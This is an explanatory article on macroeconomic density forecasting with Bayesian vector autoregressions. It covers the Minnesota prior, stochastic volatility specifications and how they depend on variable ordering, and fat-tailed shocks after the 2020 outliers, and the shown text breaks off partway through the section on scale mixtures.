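# Vector autoregressions with stochastic volatility and outlier-robust errors for macroeconomic density forecasting

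## What is a density forecast from a vector autoregression, and why does a constant error variance spoil it?

A vector autoregression (VAR) is a linear model of several economic series in which each series depends on the recent past of all of them plus an error. Central banks and academic economists use VARs to forecast output, prices, interest rates and employment. A density forecast, or predictive density, is a full probability distribution. For next quarter's growth, it gives a central figure and a probability for every range in which growth might fall. The width of the distribution depends mostly on how large the forecaster expects the errors to be. The standard VAR treats the typical size of the errors as constant, but in the United States it has more than halved, risen again and fallen back within a few decades.

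### The equations

Christopher Sims proposed VARs in 1980 as a replacement for the large macroeconomic models of the 1960s, as Miranda-Agrippino and Ricco recount in *Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* (2018). The smallest useful case has two series, output growth g and inflation π, and one lag:

gₜ = c₁ + a₁₁gₜ₋₁ + a₁₂πₜ₋₁ + u₁ₜ

πₜ = c₂ + a₂₁gₜ₋₁ + a₂₂πₜ₋₁ + u₂ₜ

Here t counts quarters, the c's are intercepts, and a₁₂ measures how much last quarter's inflation shifts the forecast of this quarter's growth. The errors u₁ₜ and u₂ₜ are the parts of this quarter's growth and inflation that the equations don't predict from last quarter's figures. Each error has a variance, and the two have a covariance because surprises in growth and inflation often occur together. The two variances and the covariance make up the symmetric 2×2 matrix Σ.

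With n series and p lags, the series go into a vector yₜ and the coefficients into matrices:

yₜ = c + A₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Aₚyₜ₋ₚ + uₜ,  uₜ ~ N(0, Σ)

The last part means that the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Because Σ has no time subscript, this is a constant-variance (or homoskedastic) model, in which the errors for a quarter in 1974 come from the same distribution as those for a quarter in 1996.

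### Too many coefficients, and the Minnesota prior

Each equation has np + 1 coefficients, so the whole system has n(np + 1). Two series with one lag need six coefficients, and four series with four lags need 68, or 17 per equation. A forecaster in early 1985 with quarterly data from 1961 had 96 observations to estimate them from. The model of ten monthly series in *Forecasting and Conditional Projection Using Realistic Prior Distributions* (Doan, Litterman and Sims, 1983) has 600 coefficients on lagged variables and 55 free parameters in Σ.

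Ordinary least squares fits that many coefficients partly to noise. Doan and colleagues put the trouble in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian starts from a prior distribution over the coefficients and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each possible set of coefficients. The product, rescaled so that it integrates to one, is the posterior distribution:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) × p(θ)

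where θ stands for all the unknown parameters. Least squares roughly corresponds to a flat prior. A flat prior looks like an admission of ignorance, but it puts high probability on very large coefficients, and models with very large coefficients forecast erratically and imply explosive paths. Forecasters who avoided Bayesian methods therefore had to delete variables and lags by hand, which amounts to certainty that the deleted coefficients are zero. Nobody had that certainty.

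Doan and colleagues used a prior based on earlier work by Litterman. It became known as the Minnesota prior because Litterman was at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and Sims was at the University of Minnesota. The prior centres every equation on a random walk with drift, in which next period's value equals this period's value plus a constant and an error. The prior mean is therefore one for the first lag of a series in its own equation and zero for every other lag coefficient. No economic theory implies a random walk, but it crudely describes the behaviour of many economic series and is a hard benchmark to beat.

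A coefficient's prior variance determines how easily the data can move it from its prior mean. In Miranda-Agrippino and Ricco's notation, the variance for a series' own lag ℓ is λ₁²/f(ℓ), where f rises with the lag, so coefficients on distant lags stay closer to zero. Coefficients on the lags of other series have the same variance times a correction for units, and many versions reduce it further. The parameter λ₁ sets the overall tightness. At zero, the VAR becomes a set of separate univariate models, and as λ₁ grows, the posterior approaches one based on the sample alone. Values in between add a little bias but greatly reduce estimation noise.

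Clark (2009), in *Real-Time Density Forecasts from VARs with Stochastic Volatility*, gives typical settings for quarterly US data. The overall tightness is 0.2 and the cross-equation tightness is 0.5, with linear decay in the lags. These settings give a prior standard deviation of 0.2 on a first own lag, 0.05 on a fourth own lag, and 0.1 on the first lag of another series before the correction for units. Clark centred the prior for the first own lag of GDP growth on 0.25, because GDP growth is much less persistent than a random walk, and used 0.8 for unemployment, inflation and the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's main policy rate. A VAR with this kind of prior is called a Bayesian VAR, or BVAR.

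### From the posterior to a predictive density

A forecaster who knew the coefficients and Σ exactly would still not know next quarter's errors. In practice the coefficients and Σ are uncertain too. The predictive density takes in both kinds of ignorance by averaging over the posterior:

p(future | data) = ∫ p(future | θ, data) p(θ | data) dθ

The first term under the integral is the distribution of future values for one set of parameters. The second weights each set by its posterior probability. Doan and colleagues complained that conventional models, which skip this averaging, imply forecast distributions that are "almost invariably too optimistic".

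The integral has no standard form for horizons beyond one period, where the horizon is the number of periods between the last observation used and the period forecast, so forecasters simulate it. In an example with invented coefficients, one draw from the posterior might set growth equal to 2.5 plus 0.25 times last quarter's growth minus 0.1 times last quarter's inflation, and inflation equal to 0.4 plus 0.05 times last quarter's growth plus 0.8 times last quarter's inflation. If growth was 2 percent and inflation 3 percent, the equations give 2.7 and 2.9 for the next quarter. The computer then draws a pair of errors from a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, say −1.5 and 0.4, and adds them to get growth of 1.2 and inflation of 3.3. Those values go back into the equations and give 2.5 and 3.1 for the following quarter, before new errors, and continuing this way to the last horizon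 completes one path. Each new path starts with a fresh draw of the parameters. A histogram of the values from several thousand paths (Clark used 10,000) at a given horizon approximates the predictive density.

Central banks want the whole distribution because many of their questions are about its tails, such as the probability of a recession or of inflation above some threshold. A point forecast of 3 percent growth is compatible with almost any probability of recession, depending on the spread of outcomes around it. Clark noted that by 2010 the central banks of Canada, England, Norway, South Africa and Sweden routinely published fan charts, which show bands of decreasing probability spreading out around a central forecast. The Federal Reserve began publishing qualitative indications of the uncertainty around its outlook in 2008.

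However, as Martin, Frazier and colleagues stress in *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance* (2023), the predictive density covers all uncertainty only conditional on the assumed model. If the model holds Σ constant but the economy's error variances change over time, integrating over the posterior of Σ does not fix this misspecification.

### One variance for a volatile period and a calm one

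The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *International Economic Trends* (2005) put the standard deviation of quarterly US real GDP growth at 4.7 percentage points before 1984 and 2.1 after. These figures are enough to show the problem with a constant error variance if we use them as the standard deviations of a model's errors. This overstates the errors only slightly, because growth is hard to predict from its own past. With a lag coefficient of 0.25, the error's standard deviation is about 3 percent below that of growth.

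A single variance estimated from 1960 to 2006 draws on 96 quarters before 1984 and 92 from 1984 on. With the two periods weighted equally, the pooled variance is (4.7² + 2.1²)/2 = 13.25, so the standard deviation is about 3.6. Under a normal distribution, a 70 percent interval extends 1.04 standard deviations either side of the centre. If the centre is right on average, the results are as follows.

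| Period | Actual standard deviation | Correct 70% interval | Interval from the pooled variance | Outcomes inside the pooled interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile | 4.7 | ±4.9 | ±3.8 | 58% |
| Calm | 2.1 | ±2.2 | ±3.8 | 93% |

The pooled interval is too narrow in the volatile period and much too wide in the calm one. The pooled variance also distorts the probabilities of particular events. With a central forecast of 3 percent, it implies about a 20 percent chance that growth turns negative next quarter, whereas the correct figure is 8 percent in the calm period and 26 percent in the volatile one.

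Accounting for parameter uncertainty does not fix the forecast. With 188 observations, the standard error of the pooled standard deviation is only about 0.2, so its posterior lies almost entirely between 3.2 and 4.1. That leaves almost no probability for 2.1 and 4.7, the two values that actually held. More data with the same mix would only narrow the posterior around the wrong value.

Estimated models give results much like this arithmetic. Clark made forecasts for 1985 to 2008 with a constant-variance BVAR, using only the data available at each date and starting every estimation sample in 1961. One quarter ahead, the nominal 70 percent intervals for growth, unemployment, inflation and the funds rate contained 84 to 95 percent of outcomes.

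An obvious remedy is to discard the old data. Clark tried using only the latest 20 years, which brought coverage down to between 74 and 91 percent, but the intervals were still clearly too wide for most series. A short window can also make the intervals too narrow. In late 2008, a forecaster who had estimated the variance from 1985 onwards would have used a standard deviation of about 2.1. If the old volatility of 4.7 had returned in full, the resulting 70 percent interval would have contained only 36 percent of outcomes. With a central forecast of 3 percent, the probability of a quarter with growth below −5 would have been about one in 14,000, against one in 23 with the larger standard deviation. Split samples and rolling windows work if breaks in volatility are rare and forecasters notice them promptly. Clark argues for something more flexible because breaks that once looked permanent can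 reverse.

### How much volatility has moved

The US record gives that argument a good deal of support. Inflation was under 2 percent in the mid-1960s and had passed 12 percent a decade later, according to Hakkio's *The Great Moderation*, a history written for the Federal Reserve. In *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?*, Stock and Watson (2003) measured growth over four quarters, which smooths out some of the quarterly noise. The standard deviation of that growth was 2.0 percentage points in the 1960s, 2.7 in the 1970s, 2.6 in the 1980s and 1.5 from 1990 to 2001.

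Economists call the period of lower volatility that began in the mid-1980s the Great Moderation. Stock and Watson compared the years from 1984 to 2001 with those from 1960 to 1983 and found that the standard deviation of GDP growth had fallen to 0.59 times its earlier value, and that of changes in inflation to 0.48 times. About 40 percent of the 168 series they tested had a significant break in their error variance between 1983 and 1985. But the standard deviation of changes in the ten-year Treasury yield rose to 1.13 times its earlier value, which is a problem for any model that scales all variances up and down together.

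The series in a VAR can become less volatile because the errors shrink or because the coefficients change so that the effect of a given error dies out faster. Stock and Watson found some change in the coefficients, but not nearly enough to explain the drop in volatility, most of which came from smaller forecast errors. This is the main empirical reason for keeping A₁ to Aₚ fixed and letting Σ vary over time, although Stock and Watson acknowledged that work by Cogley and Sargent partly conflicted with this finding.

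Economists disagree about why the errors shrank. Stock and Watson credited improved policy with 10 to 25 percent of the moderation and attributed most of the rest to various kinds of luck. Hakkio cites the reply of Charles Bean, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, that we observe only the consequences of shocks, so better policy could make the same shocks look smaller. This dispute doesn't affect a density forecast, because the error uₜ is whatever the equations failed to predict, and its variance fell whichever explanation is right.

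Volatility then rose in the recession of 2007 to 2009, which by Clark's estimates largely reversed the moderation in GDP growth, though Clark thought the reversal was probably temporary. Hakkio reports that by 2013, Clark's updated figures showed volatility back near its level during the Great Moderation. The pandemic brought much larger changes. Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, report that US payroll employment fell by about 15 percent from March to April 2020, nearly 16 times the previous largest monthly decline. Real income rose by about 12 percent in the same month.

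### Two channels from variances to forecasts

Put the missing subscript back, so that the errors have covariance matrix Σₜ, and two things change.

The first is the weight each observation gets when the forecaster estimates the coefficients. Take a single equation with one regressor, yₜ = a·xₜ + uₜ, a flat prior and known error variances σₜ². The best estimate is

â = sum(xₜyₜ/σₜ²) / sum(xₜ²/σₜ²)

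A quarter with a standard deviation of 4.7 gets about a fifth of the weight of a quarter with 2.1, since (4.7/2.1)² is 5.0. Under a constant variance the σ's cancel and the estimator becomes ordinary least squares. In an autoregression the regressor is last quarter's value of the same series, so xₜ² is also about five times larger in volatile times. Least squares therefore gives volatile quarters roughly five times as much influence on the estimate as calm ones, whereas dividing by σₜ² makes their influence roughly equal. A BVAR weights the data in the same way and gives the prior its own weight.

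A single monthly fall 16 times the previous record adds as much to a sum of squares as 256 falls the size of that record. Carriero and colleagues found that forecasts from constant-variance BVARs were often distorted after March 2020.

The second channel is the width of the predictive density. The simulated errors for next quarter should be drawn using next quarter's covariance matrix, but a pooled Σ is an average over decades, and a single outlier can permanently distort it. Suppose the errors in a monthly employment equation have had a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points for 60 years, and then one error of −15 occurs. Its square, divided by the 720 months in the sample, adds 225/720, or 0.31, to a variance of 0.06. The estimated standard deviation rises to about 0.6, and every later interval is nearly two and a half times as wide as before, even if the economy becomes quiet.

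With fixed coefficients and ordinary, moderate shifts in variance, least squares still converges on the right coefficients, though more slowly than it could, so the loss from bad weights shrinks as the sample grows, but the error in the forecast's width does not. Changing variances therefore matter more for density forecasts than for point forecasts, which depend on them mainly through the coefficients.

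Stochastic volatility models, in which the logarithm of each error variance follows its own random process, affect both the coefficient estimates and the width of the forecast density. To weight April 2020 properly when estimating coefficients, a forecaster needs to know only that its variance was enormous, but setting the width for May also requires judging whether the variance will stay high or drop straight back.

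## How can the error variances be made to change over time?

A forecaster needs an equation for how the error variance changes from month to month to judge in April whether May's errors will still be large. Stochastic volatility (SV) provides this equation for each series. With several series, the forecaster also needs a rule for combining the separate variances into a covariance matrix. The usual rule has the drawback that the density forecast depends on the order in which the forecaster lists the series.

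### One series

Write the error in a single equation as

uₜ = √λₜ · εₜ,  εₜ ~ N(0, 1)

where λₜ is the error variance in period t. Its logarithm, ln λₜ, is the log-volatility. Nobody observes the log-volatility, so the model treats it as an unobserved state and infers it from the size of the errors in and around period t. In the simplest version it follows a random walk:

ln λₜ = ln λₜ₋₁ + eₜ,  eₜ ~ N(0, φ)

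Working in logarithms keeps the variance positive for any innovation eₜ and makes changes proportional. The parameter φ, the variance of eₜ, determines how fast volatility moves. If φ is 0.05 in a monthly model, the innovations have a standard deviation of √0.05, or about 0.22, and a positive innovation of that size raises the error's standard deviation by about 12 percent.

The main alternative is a stationary autoregression, which pulls the log-volatility back towards a long-run mean μ:

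ln λₜ = μ + ρ(ln λₜ₋₁ − μ) + eₜ,  |ρ| < 1

Both versions differ from GARCH and Markov-switching models, which also let the variance change over time. In a GARCH model, the variance is a fixed function of past variances and past squared errors, so it has no shocks of its own. In a Markov-switching model, the variance jumps between a few levels. Karapanagiotidis (2014), in *Improving Bayesian VAR density forecasts through autoregressive Wishart Stochastic Volatility*, argues that the volatility of a real economy changes too often and takes too many values for such a model.

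### How far ahead a random walk can be trusted

Suppose t is the last period with data. Adding up the innovations gives the log-volatility h periods later:

ln λₜ₊ₕ = ln λₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + eₜ₊ₕ

The sum of h independent normal innovations is itself normal, with mean zero and variance hφ. If x is normal with mean zero and variance s², the mean of exp(x) is exp(s²/2). The expected future variance is therefore

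E[λₜ₊ₕ] = λₜ exp(hφ/2)

At a horizon of 24 months with φ = 0.05, the exponent is 0.6 and the expected variance is 1.8 times today's, or 3.3 times with φ = 0.10. The variance grows on average even though log-volatility is as likely to fall as to rise. This is because a rise of 1 in log-volatility increases the variance by 172 percent, while a fall of 1 reduces it by only 63 percent. The median future variance stays at λₜ.

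The growth therefore comes from a minority of simulated paths on which volatility has become very high. These paths widen the tails of the predictive density much more than its middle, so the density has fat tails at long horizons even when the errors are normal. With φ = 0.05 and today's variance known, a 70 percent interval for the error 24 months ahead extends 1.07 of today's standard deviations either side of zero under the random walk, compared with 1.04 if the variance stayed constant. A 95 percent interval extends 2.79 instead of 1.96, which makes it more than 40 percent wider.

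Karapanagiotidis objects that under a random walk the expected variance grows without limit as the horizon lengthens, and that if φ is larger for one series than for another, so does the ratio of their expected variances. A stationary log-volatility avoids both problems because the error variance then has a finite long-run mean, exp(μ + φ/(2(1 − ρ²))). Cogley and Sargent justified the random walk in their 2005 VAR as a way to capture "permanent shifts in the innovation variance", which the Great Moderation seemed to be.

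How much the choice matters depends on where volatility starts. The table gives the expected variance 24 months ahead as a multiple of a normal level exp(μ), with φ = 0.05 and illustrative values of ρ.

| Log-volatility process | Starting at the normal level | Starting at 16 times the normal level |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.8 | 29 |
| Autoregression, ρ = 0.99 | 1.6 | 14 |
| Autoregression, ρ = 0.95 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

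The three processes give similar results in ordinary times but differ by a factor of ten after a large jump. No single value of ρ suits both of the major volatility events in the US record. Volatility fell in the mid-1980s and stayed low for more than twenty years, during which a process with ρ = 0.95 would have kept predicting a return to the old average. In 2020, the random walk projected the spring's enormous volatility forward, and Carriero and colleagues regarded the resulting forecast uncertainty as exaggerated. This is a reason to treat one-off spikes separately from the log-volatility.

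### Centred and non-centred forms

Economists write the same volatility process in two ways. Shang, Wang and Woźniak (2026), in *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions*, set them side by side, with xₜ as the underlying state:

Centred: λₜ = exp(xₜ),  xₜ = ρxₜ₋₁ + eₜ,  eₜ ~ N(0, ω²)

Non-centred: λₜ = exp(ωxₜ),  xₜ = ρxₜ₋₁ + eₜ,  eₜ ~ N(0, 1)

The centred form puts the size of the volatility shocks inside the state equation, and the non-centred form moves it outside as a multiplier. For any given ω they describe the same variances, with ω² equal to the φ used above, but they normally come with different priors. The centred form has an inverse gamma prior on ω², whose density falls to zero as ω² approaches zero. This rules out a constant variance, however small the prior's typical values. The non-centred form has a gamma prior on ω², which peaks at zero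 if ω has a normal prior centred on zero. If a series shows no sign of changing volatility, the posterior can then concentrate on a constant variance, with every λₜ equal to 1.

Centring the prior for the λ's on 1 sets their scale, which the data can't determine in a multivariate model. The model multiplies the λ's by a matrix of other parameters, and doubling every λ while halving that matrix leaves the covariance matrix unchanged.

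Shang and colleagues tested both forms on ten US quarterly series, forecasting from the end of 2020 to the third quarter of 2025. On average across models, the non-centred versions gave the actual outcomes a probability density about 6 percent higher one quarter ahead and 15 percent higher four quarters ahead. Point forecasts differed by less than 1 percent. But among the six pairs of models that differ only in this respect, the non-centred model did better in just four at each horizon. With at most 19 quarters to forecast, this is weak evidence that the non-centred form improves accuracy.

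### From separate variances to a covariance matrix

A VAR has an error covariance matrix Σₜ at every date, and its entries can't all vary freely. For example, if two variances stayed at 1 while their covariance rose to 1.2, the correlation would exceed one. Economists therefore build Σₜ from pieces that always give a valid matrix, and the constructions differ mainly in which pieces stay fixed.

Cogley and Sargent put the series in an order and let each error depend on the errors above it. With growth first and inflation second,

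u₁ₜ = v₁ₜ

u₂ₜ = b·u₁ₜ + v₂ₜ

where v₁ₜ and v₂ₜ are independent shocks with their own log-volatilities. The variance of the growth error is λ₁ₜ, the covariance is bλ₁ₜ, and the variance of the inflation error is b²λ₁ₜ + λ₂ₜ. For n series, the coefficients go into a triangular matrix B, with ones on the diagonal and zeros above it, and the variances into a diagonal matrix Λₜ:

Σₜ = B⁻¹Λₜ(B⁻¹)′

This is Cholesky SV, named after the decomposition of a matrix into triangular factors. It has n log-volatilities and n(n − 1)/2 fixed coefficients in B. In Carriero and colleagues' version, the innovations to the log-volatilities can be correlated, so payrolls and industrial production can become volatile together. Correlations between the errors themselves can change, but only through changes in the variances. With b = 0.5 and both λ's equal to 1, the correlation between the growth and inflation errors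 is 0.45. If λ₁ₜ rises to 4, the model raises the correlation to 0.71, whether or not the data support that increase.

Primiceri, also in 2005, removed this restriction by letting every coefficient in B follow its own random walk. The covariance matrix can then take any path, but a model with n variables has n(n − 1)/2 more unobserved series, which means six more for four variables and 190 more for twenty. Chan (2023), in *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility*, calls this perhaps the most widely used SV specification in empirical macroeconomics, at least for small systems.

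Common SV goes to the other extreme and multiplies one fixed matrix by a single moving factor:

Σₜ = λₜΣ

Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2012) proposed adding common stochastic volatility (SV) to large VARs in *Common Drifting Volatility in Large Bayesian VARs*, having noticed that estimated volatilities tend to rise and fall together. Chan recounts that in the 2016 version they estimated the volatilities of 14 major US series separately and found that one common component explained about 66 percent of the variation. Common SV can't represent the remaining third, because it requires all correlations to stay constant and all variances to move in proportion. The variances of Treasury yields did not move in proportion to the others during the Great Moderation.

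In exchange, common SV is very fast to estimate. Each round of estimation inverts a matrix whose size depends on the number of coefficients. With n series and k coefficients per equation, this takes on the order of n³k³ operations in a general SV model and n³ + k³ in common SV. For 20 series and four lags, k is 81, so the count falls from about 4.3 billion to about 540,000. Newer methods have removed much of this advantage by estimating Cholesky SV one equation at a time, although according to Chan it is still an order of magnitude slower. The faster computation also requires a prior that treats a series' own lags and other series' lags alike, which rules out the extra tightness on other series' lags that many Minnesota priors include.

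Factor SV lies between these. A few unobserved factors fₜ, each with its own changing variance, affect all the series, and each series also has a shock of its own:

uₜ = Lfₜ + vₜ,  Σₜ = LGₜL′ + Dₜ

L is an n × r matrix of loadings, which measure how strongly each error responds to each of the r factors. Gₜ and Dₜ are diagonal matrices containing the variances of the factors and of the individual shocks. All correlation between errors comes from the factors, so correlations rise when a factor becomes more volatile. At any date the error covariance matrix depends on nr + n + r numbers, compared with n(n + 1)/2 for an unrestricted one. With 20 series and two factors, that is 62 instead of 210. The forecaster must either choose r or include many factors and use a prior that shrinks the later ones towards zero. As of 2023, Chan found factor SV common in finance but still rare in large macroeconomic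 VARs.

The table below compares the constructions for 20 series, with two factors in the last row. The counts exclude the few parameters that govern how the time-varying components evolve.

| Model | Σₜ | Moving parts | Fixed parameters | What cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common SV | λₜΣ | 1 | 210 | Correlations and the ratios between variances |
| Cholesky SV | B⁻¹Λₜ(B⁻¹)′ | 20 | 190 | Each error's coefficients on the errors above it |
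| Primiceri's model | Bₜ⁻¹Λₜ(Bₜ⁻¹)′ | 210 | 0 | Nothing |
| Factor SV | LGₜL′ + Dₜ | 22 | 40 | The loadings on the factors |

### Why the order of the variables matters

Any valid constant covariance matrix Σ has a triangular decomposition for every ordering of the variables, so the ordering affects the results only through the priors on the parts of the decomposition. When the variances change over time, the ordering also determines which covariance matrices the model can produce.

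In the growth and inflation example with b = 0.5, both λ's are 1 in a quiet quarter, so the growth error has variance 1, the inflation error has variance 1.25 and the covariance is 0.5. If λ₁ₜ then rises to 4 in a volatile quarter, the growth variance becomes 4, the inflation variance 2 and the covariance 2. The coefficient of inflation errors on growth errors is 0.5 in both quarters, as it must be in this model. If a second forecaster lists inflation first, the coefficient of growth errors on inflation errors must be fixed instead, but it is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 in the quiet quarter and 2/2 = 1 in the volatile one. The two forecasters therefore have different models, although they have the same data and the same equations for growth and inflation. The conflict disappears only if the variances always move in proportion, in which case Cholesky SV reduces to common SV.

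Shocks to volatility also spread asymmetrically. A jump in λ₁ₜ raises the variance of both errors, but a jump in λ₂ₜ raises only the variance of the inflation error. Karapanagiotidis points out that this difference depends only on the arbitrary order in which the forecaster lists the series.

Primiceri's model can produce any covariance matrix with the variables in any order, but the probability it assigns to a given path of covariance matrices depends on the order. Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Shin (2021), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Variable Ordering in Multivariate Stochastic Volatility Models*, give an example with no lags and both λ's fixed at 1, in which the coefficient linking the second error to the first is drawn afresh each period from a standard normal distribution. The first series is then normal, while the second is the sum of a normal shock and a product of two normal variables,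 which gives it fatter tails. Its kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that equals 3 for a normal distribution, is 4.5. If the order is reversed, the other series has the fatter tails.

### How much it matters in practice

Arias and colleagues then measured the effect using US data on real GDP growth, core inflation, the three-month Treasury bill rate and unemployment. They estimated Primiceri's model, in which the VAR coefficients also drift, for each of the 24 possible orders of the four series. For each order, they made forecasts one, four and eight quarters ahead from 120 successive quarters starting in 1987.

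The point forecasts barely differed across the 24 orders. One quarter ahead, the root mean squared error ranged from 2.49 to 2.58 percentage points for growth and from 0.59 to 0.60 for inflation.

The densities varied much more. The average width of a 70 percent interval one quarter ahead ranged from 4.91 to 5.63 percentage points for growth, from 1.38 to 1.53 for inflation and from 0.62 to 0.85 for the Treasury bill rate. The widest average interval for the bill rate was 37 percent wider than the narrowest, and the share of outcomes inside the intervals ranged from 72 to 86 percent. A repeat with 30 independent simulations for unemployment showed that numerical error was unlikely to explain the differences.

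The log score, which is the logarithm of the predictive density at the value that occurred, measures how much these differences affect forecast performance. For the four series jointly, the best and worst orders differed by about 0.25 per quarter one quarter ahead, so the best order gave the outcomes a density about 28 percent higher. The differences were smaller for individual series, where the best order for each gave a density higher than the worst by about 6 percent for growth, 2 percent for inflation and 16 percent for the bill rate. A forecaster interested only in output and prices one quarter ahead therefore loses little from a bad order, at least in a four-variable system.

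The forecaster also can't easily tell in advance which order of the variables will work best. The best order for forecasting the bill rate put that variable first, while the best order for unemployment put unemployment second. The worst order for each put it last. The best order for growth over the whole period ranked only tenth in 1988, so choosing an order on past performance would mean re-ranking them often.

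Conditional forecasts are more sensitive to the order of the variables. Central banks often ask what growth would be if interest rates followed a given path, and the forecast then depends on the covariances between errors. When Arias and colleagues fixed the bill rate and unemployment at the values in a survey of professional forecasters, the range of root mean squared errors for growth across the orders widened from 0.09 to 0.32 percentage points, but they could not reject equal accuracy.

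A larger test seems to give the opposite result. Sixteen monthly series can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, so Carriero and colleagues drew 640 orders at random in their work on COVID-19 outliers. They estimated a Cholesky model with fixed coefficients and an added term for outliers, and compared forecasts made in December 2019, March and April 2020, and March 2021. They measured the differences with the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which researchers normally use to check whether several runs of a simulation have reached the same distribution. The vast majority of the values were below 1.2, and they concluded that the effects of ordering were small.

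The two findings conflict less than they appear to. The Gelman–Rubin statistic, in its standard form, compares the differences between the means of the runs with the spread inside each run. If two orders gave the same mean but one density were a third wider, the statistic would be close to 1. Arias and colleagues found this pattern of similar means and different widths. The threshold of 1.2 is also generous for this purpose, because it allows the means to vary across orders with a standard deviation two-thirds as large as that of the density itself. The 640 orders are therefore good evidence that point forecasts are stable in a larger system, but much weaker evidence about the widths. The test also did not compare the densities with actual outcomes.

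Wu and Koop (2023), in *Fast, Order-Invariant Bayesian Inference in VARs using the Eigendecomposition*, compared forecasts from Cholesky SV under two orderings of 20 quarterly US series, for 1988 to 2021. One was a conventional order, with output first and financial series last, and the other was its reverse. They scored both against a model that gives the same forecasts in any order, so subtracting one relative score from the other gives the effect of the reversal. Reversing the order lowered the average log score for GDP growth by 0.16 one quarter ahead and by 0.40 four quarters ahead. The fall of 0.40 means that the model gave the outcomes a density about a third lower. For consumer prices, measured by the personal consumption deflator, the score fell by 0.02 one quarter ahead and by 0.11 four quarters ahead.

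The joint score for all 20 series fell by about 280 per quarter. Ordinary quarters can't produce a drop that large, and it probably reflects a few quarters of 2020 in which the outcomes were extremely far out in the tails. Even so, the GDP results suggest that ordering still matters in large systems. The conventional order did not harm GDP forecasts, since Cholesky SV with that order and the order-invariant model scored within 0.01 of each other at both horizons.

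### Models that give the same answer in any order

Common SV does not depend on the order of the series, since reordering them only reorders the rows and columns of Σ. Factor SV does if the forecaster makes the loadings matrix triangular, which is the usual way to identify the factors. Chan describes a result that makes this restriction unnecessary when the variances change over time and the number of factors is at most (n − 1)/2, because the data then determine the loadings up to the order and sign of the factors.

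Chan, Koop and Yu apply the same principle to Cholesky SV in *Large Order-Invariant Bayesian VARs with Stochastic Volatility* (2021). They let B be any invertible matrix instead of requiring it to be triangular, so every error can depend on every other. Changing volatility provides the information needed to estimate B without the triangular restriction. With constant variances, infinitely many B's would fit equally well, because a covariance matrix of two series contains three distinct numbers and an unrestricted B contains four. If the covariance matrix changes once, the two periods together provide six numbers. With the first period's variances normalised to 1, there are also six unknowns, the four entries of B and the two new variances. For n series, both counts are n(n + 1).

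Changes in the variances help identify B only if the variances change by different proportions. If they all double, the second covariance matrix is just twice the first and adds no information about B. This is a practical concern because US volatilities move together so much. The model also has n(n − 1)/2 more free parameters than the triangular version, or 190 more with 20 series. The data don't identify the order or signs of the shocks, but this doesn't affect forecasts, because reordering the shocks or flipping their signs leaves Σₜ unchanged. Computation remains manageable because the coefficients can still be drawn one equation at a time.

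Wu and Koop use a different decomposition:

Σₜ = UΛₜU′

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, called eigenvectors, and the diagonal of Λₜ contains the variances of the errors along them. The eigenvectors stay fixed, and the logarithms of the variances follow random walks. Reordering the series only reorders the rows of U. U has n(n − 1)/2 free parameters, the same number as a triangular B. Estimation takes a little longer than with Cholesky SV. For 20 series and four lags, 10,000 draws took 13.9 minutes, compared with 10.9.

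Wu and Koop's model instead requires the errors to be uncorrelated along the same perpendicular directions at all times, however the volatilities change. It could not reproduce both quarters in the growth and inflation example either, because they violate this restriction. The model does not depend on the order of the variables, but it still depends on their units. If the forecaster expresses inflation as a quarterly rate instead of an annual one, directions that were perpendicular no longer are, and the model becomes slightly different.

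Other order-invariant models describe the covariance matrix directly. Karapanagiotidis draws each period's matrix from a standard distribution for covariance matrices, the inverse Wishart, centred on a function of the previous matrices. Arias and colleagues compared three models of this general kind with their 24 orders of Primiceri's model. The discounted Wishart model, which gives older observations less weight when updating the matrix, forecast worse than every order, and its intervals contained far too many of the outcomes. The other two, which model the standard deviations and correlations separately, did about as well as the median order. Most models in this family involve heavy computation and don't extend well to dozens of series.

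A model can also keep the triangle and treat the order of the variables as unknown. Wu and Koop (2023), in *Estimating the ordering of variables in a VAR*, put a prior on the possible orders and estimate the order with the other parameters. Their model forecast better than the same model with one fixed order. Removing the dependence on order altogether avoids an arbitrary choice but doesn't guarantee a better density. In Shang and colleagues' forecasts for 2021 to 2025, the triangular SV models scored higher than their unrestricted counterparts.

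## How are fat tails and outliers added to the shocks?

In the SV models described so far, each shock divided by its current standard deviation follows a normal distribution, so it almost never exceeds five in absolute value. These models can therefore account for a very large shock only by raising the volatility, and the random walk projects the higher volatility into every later month. Models with fat tails or outlier states add a second source of variance that lasts only one month.

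### Why SV alone misreads a spike

Take a series whose error variance was 1 last month, with φ = 0.05, and suppose this month's error is 10. If the log-volatility rose by x, the logarithm of the joint density of that rise and that error is, apart from a constant,

−x²/(2φ) − x/2 − (10²/2)exp(−x)

The first term penalises large moves in volatility. The other two come from the normal density of an error of 10 when the variance is exp(x). The sum peaks at x = 0.95, so the most probable standard deviation is 1.6 times last month's. Even with this increase, the error is more than six standard deviations from zero, so the higher volatility does not explain it. The increase also harms the forecast, because the random walk carries it forward and makes every future interval about 60 percent wider until calmer months bring the estimate down.

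Forecasters normally estimate φ, and a spike raises the estimate. With φ = 0.5, the most likely standard deviation would be 3.1 times last month's. A higher φ also makes the estimated volatility more erratic in ordinary months.

The estimates for US payroll growth in 2020 followed this pattern. Carriero and colleagues re-estimated their SV model as each month's data arrived. The standard deviation of the payroll error was below 10 annualised percentage points before the pandemic and rose to nearly 60 in April. It was still around 20 in the estimates that used data through September.

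### A normal shock with a random scale

The usual remedy multiplies the shock by a random scale sₜ, drawn afresh each period:

vₜ = √λₜ · sₜ · εₜ,  εₜ ~ N(0, 1)

The shock is normal given sₜ. When sₜ is unknown, the shock's distribution is an average of normal distributions with different widths, called a scale mixture of normals. Its kurtosis is 3·E[sₜ⁴]/(E[sₜ²])². Because E[sₜ⁴] is greater than (E[sₜ²])² whenever the scale varies, the kurtosis then exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution.

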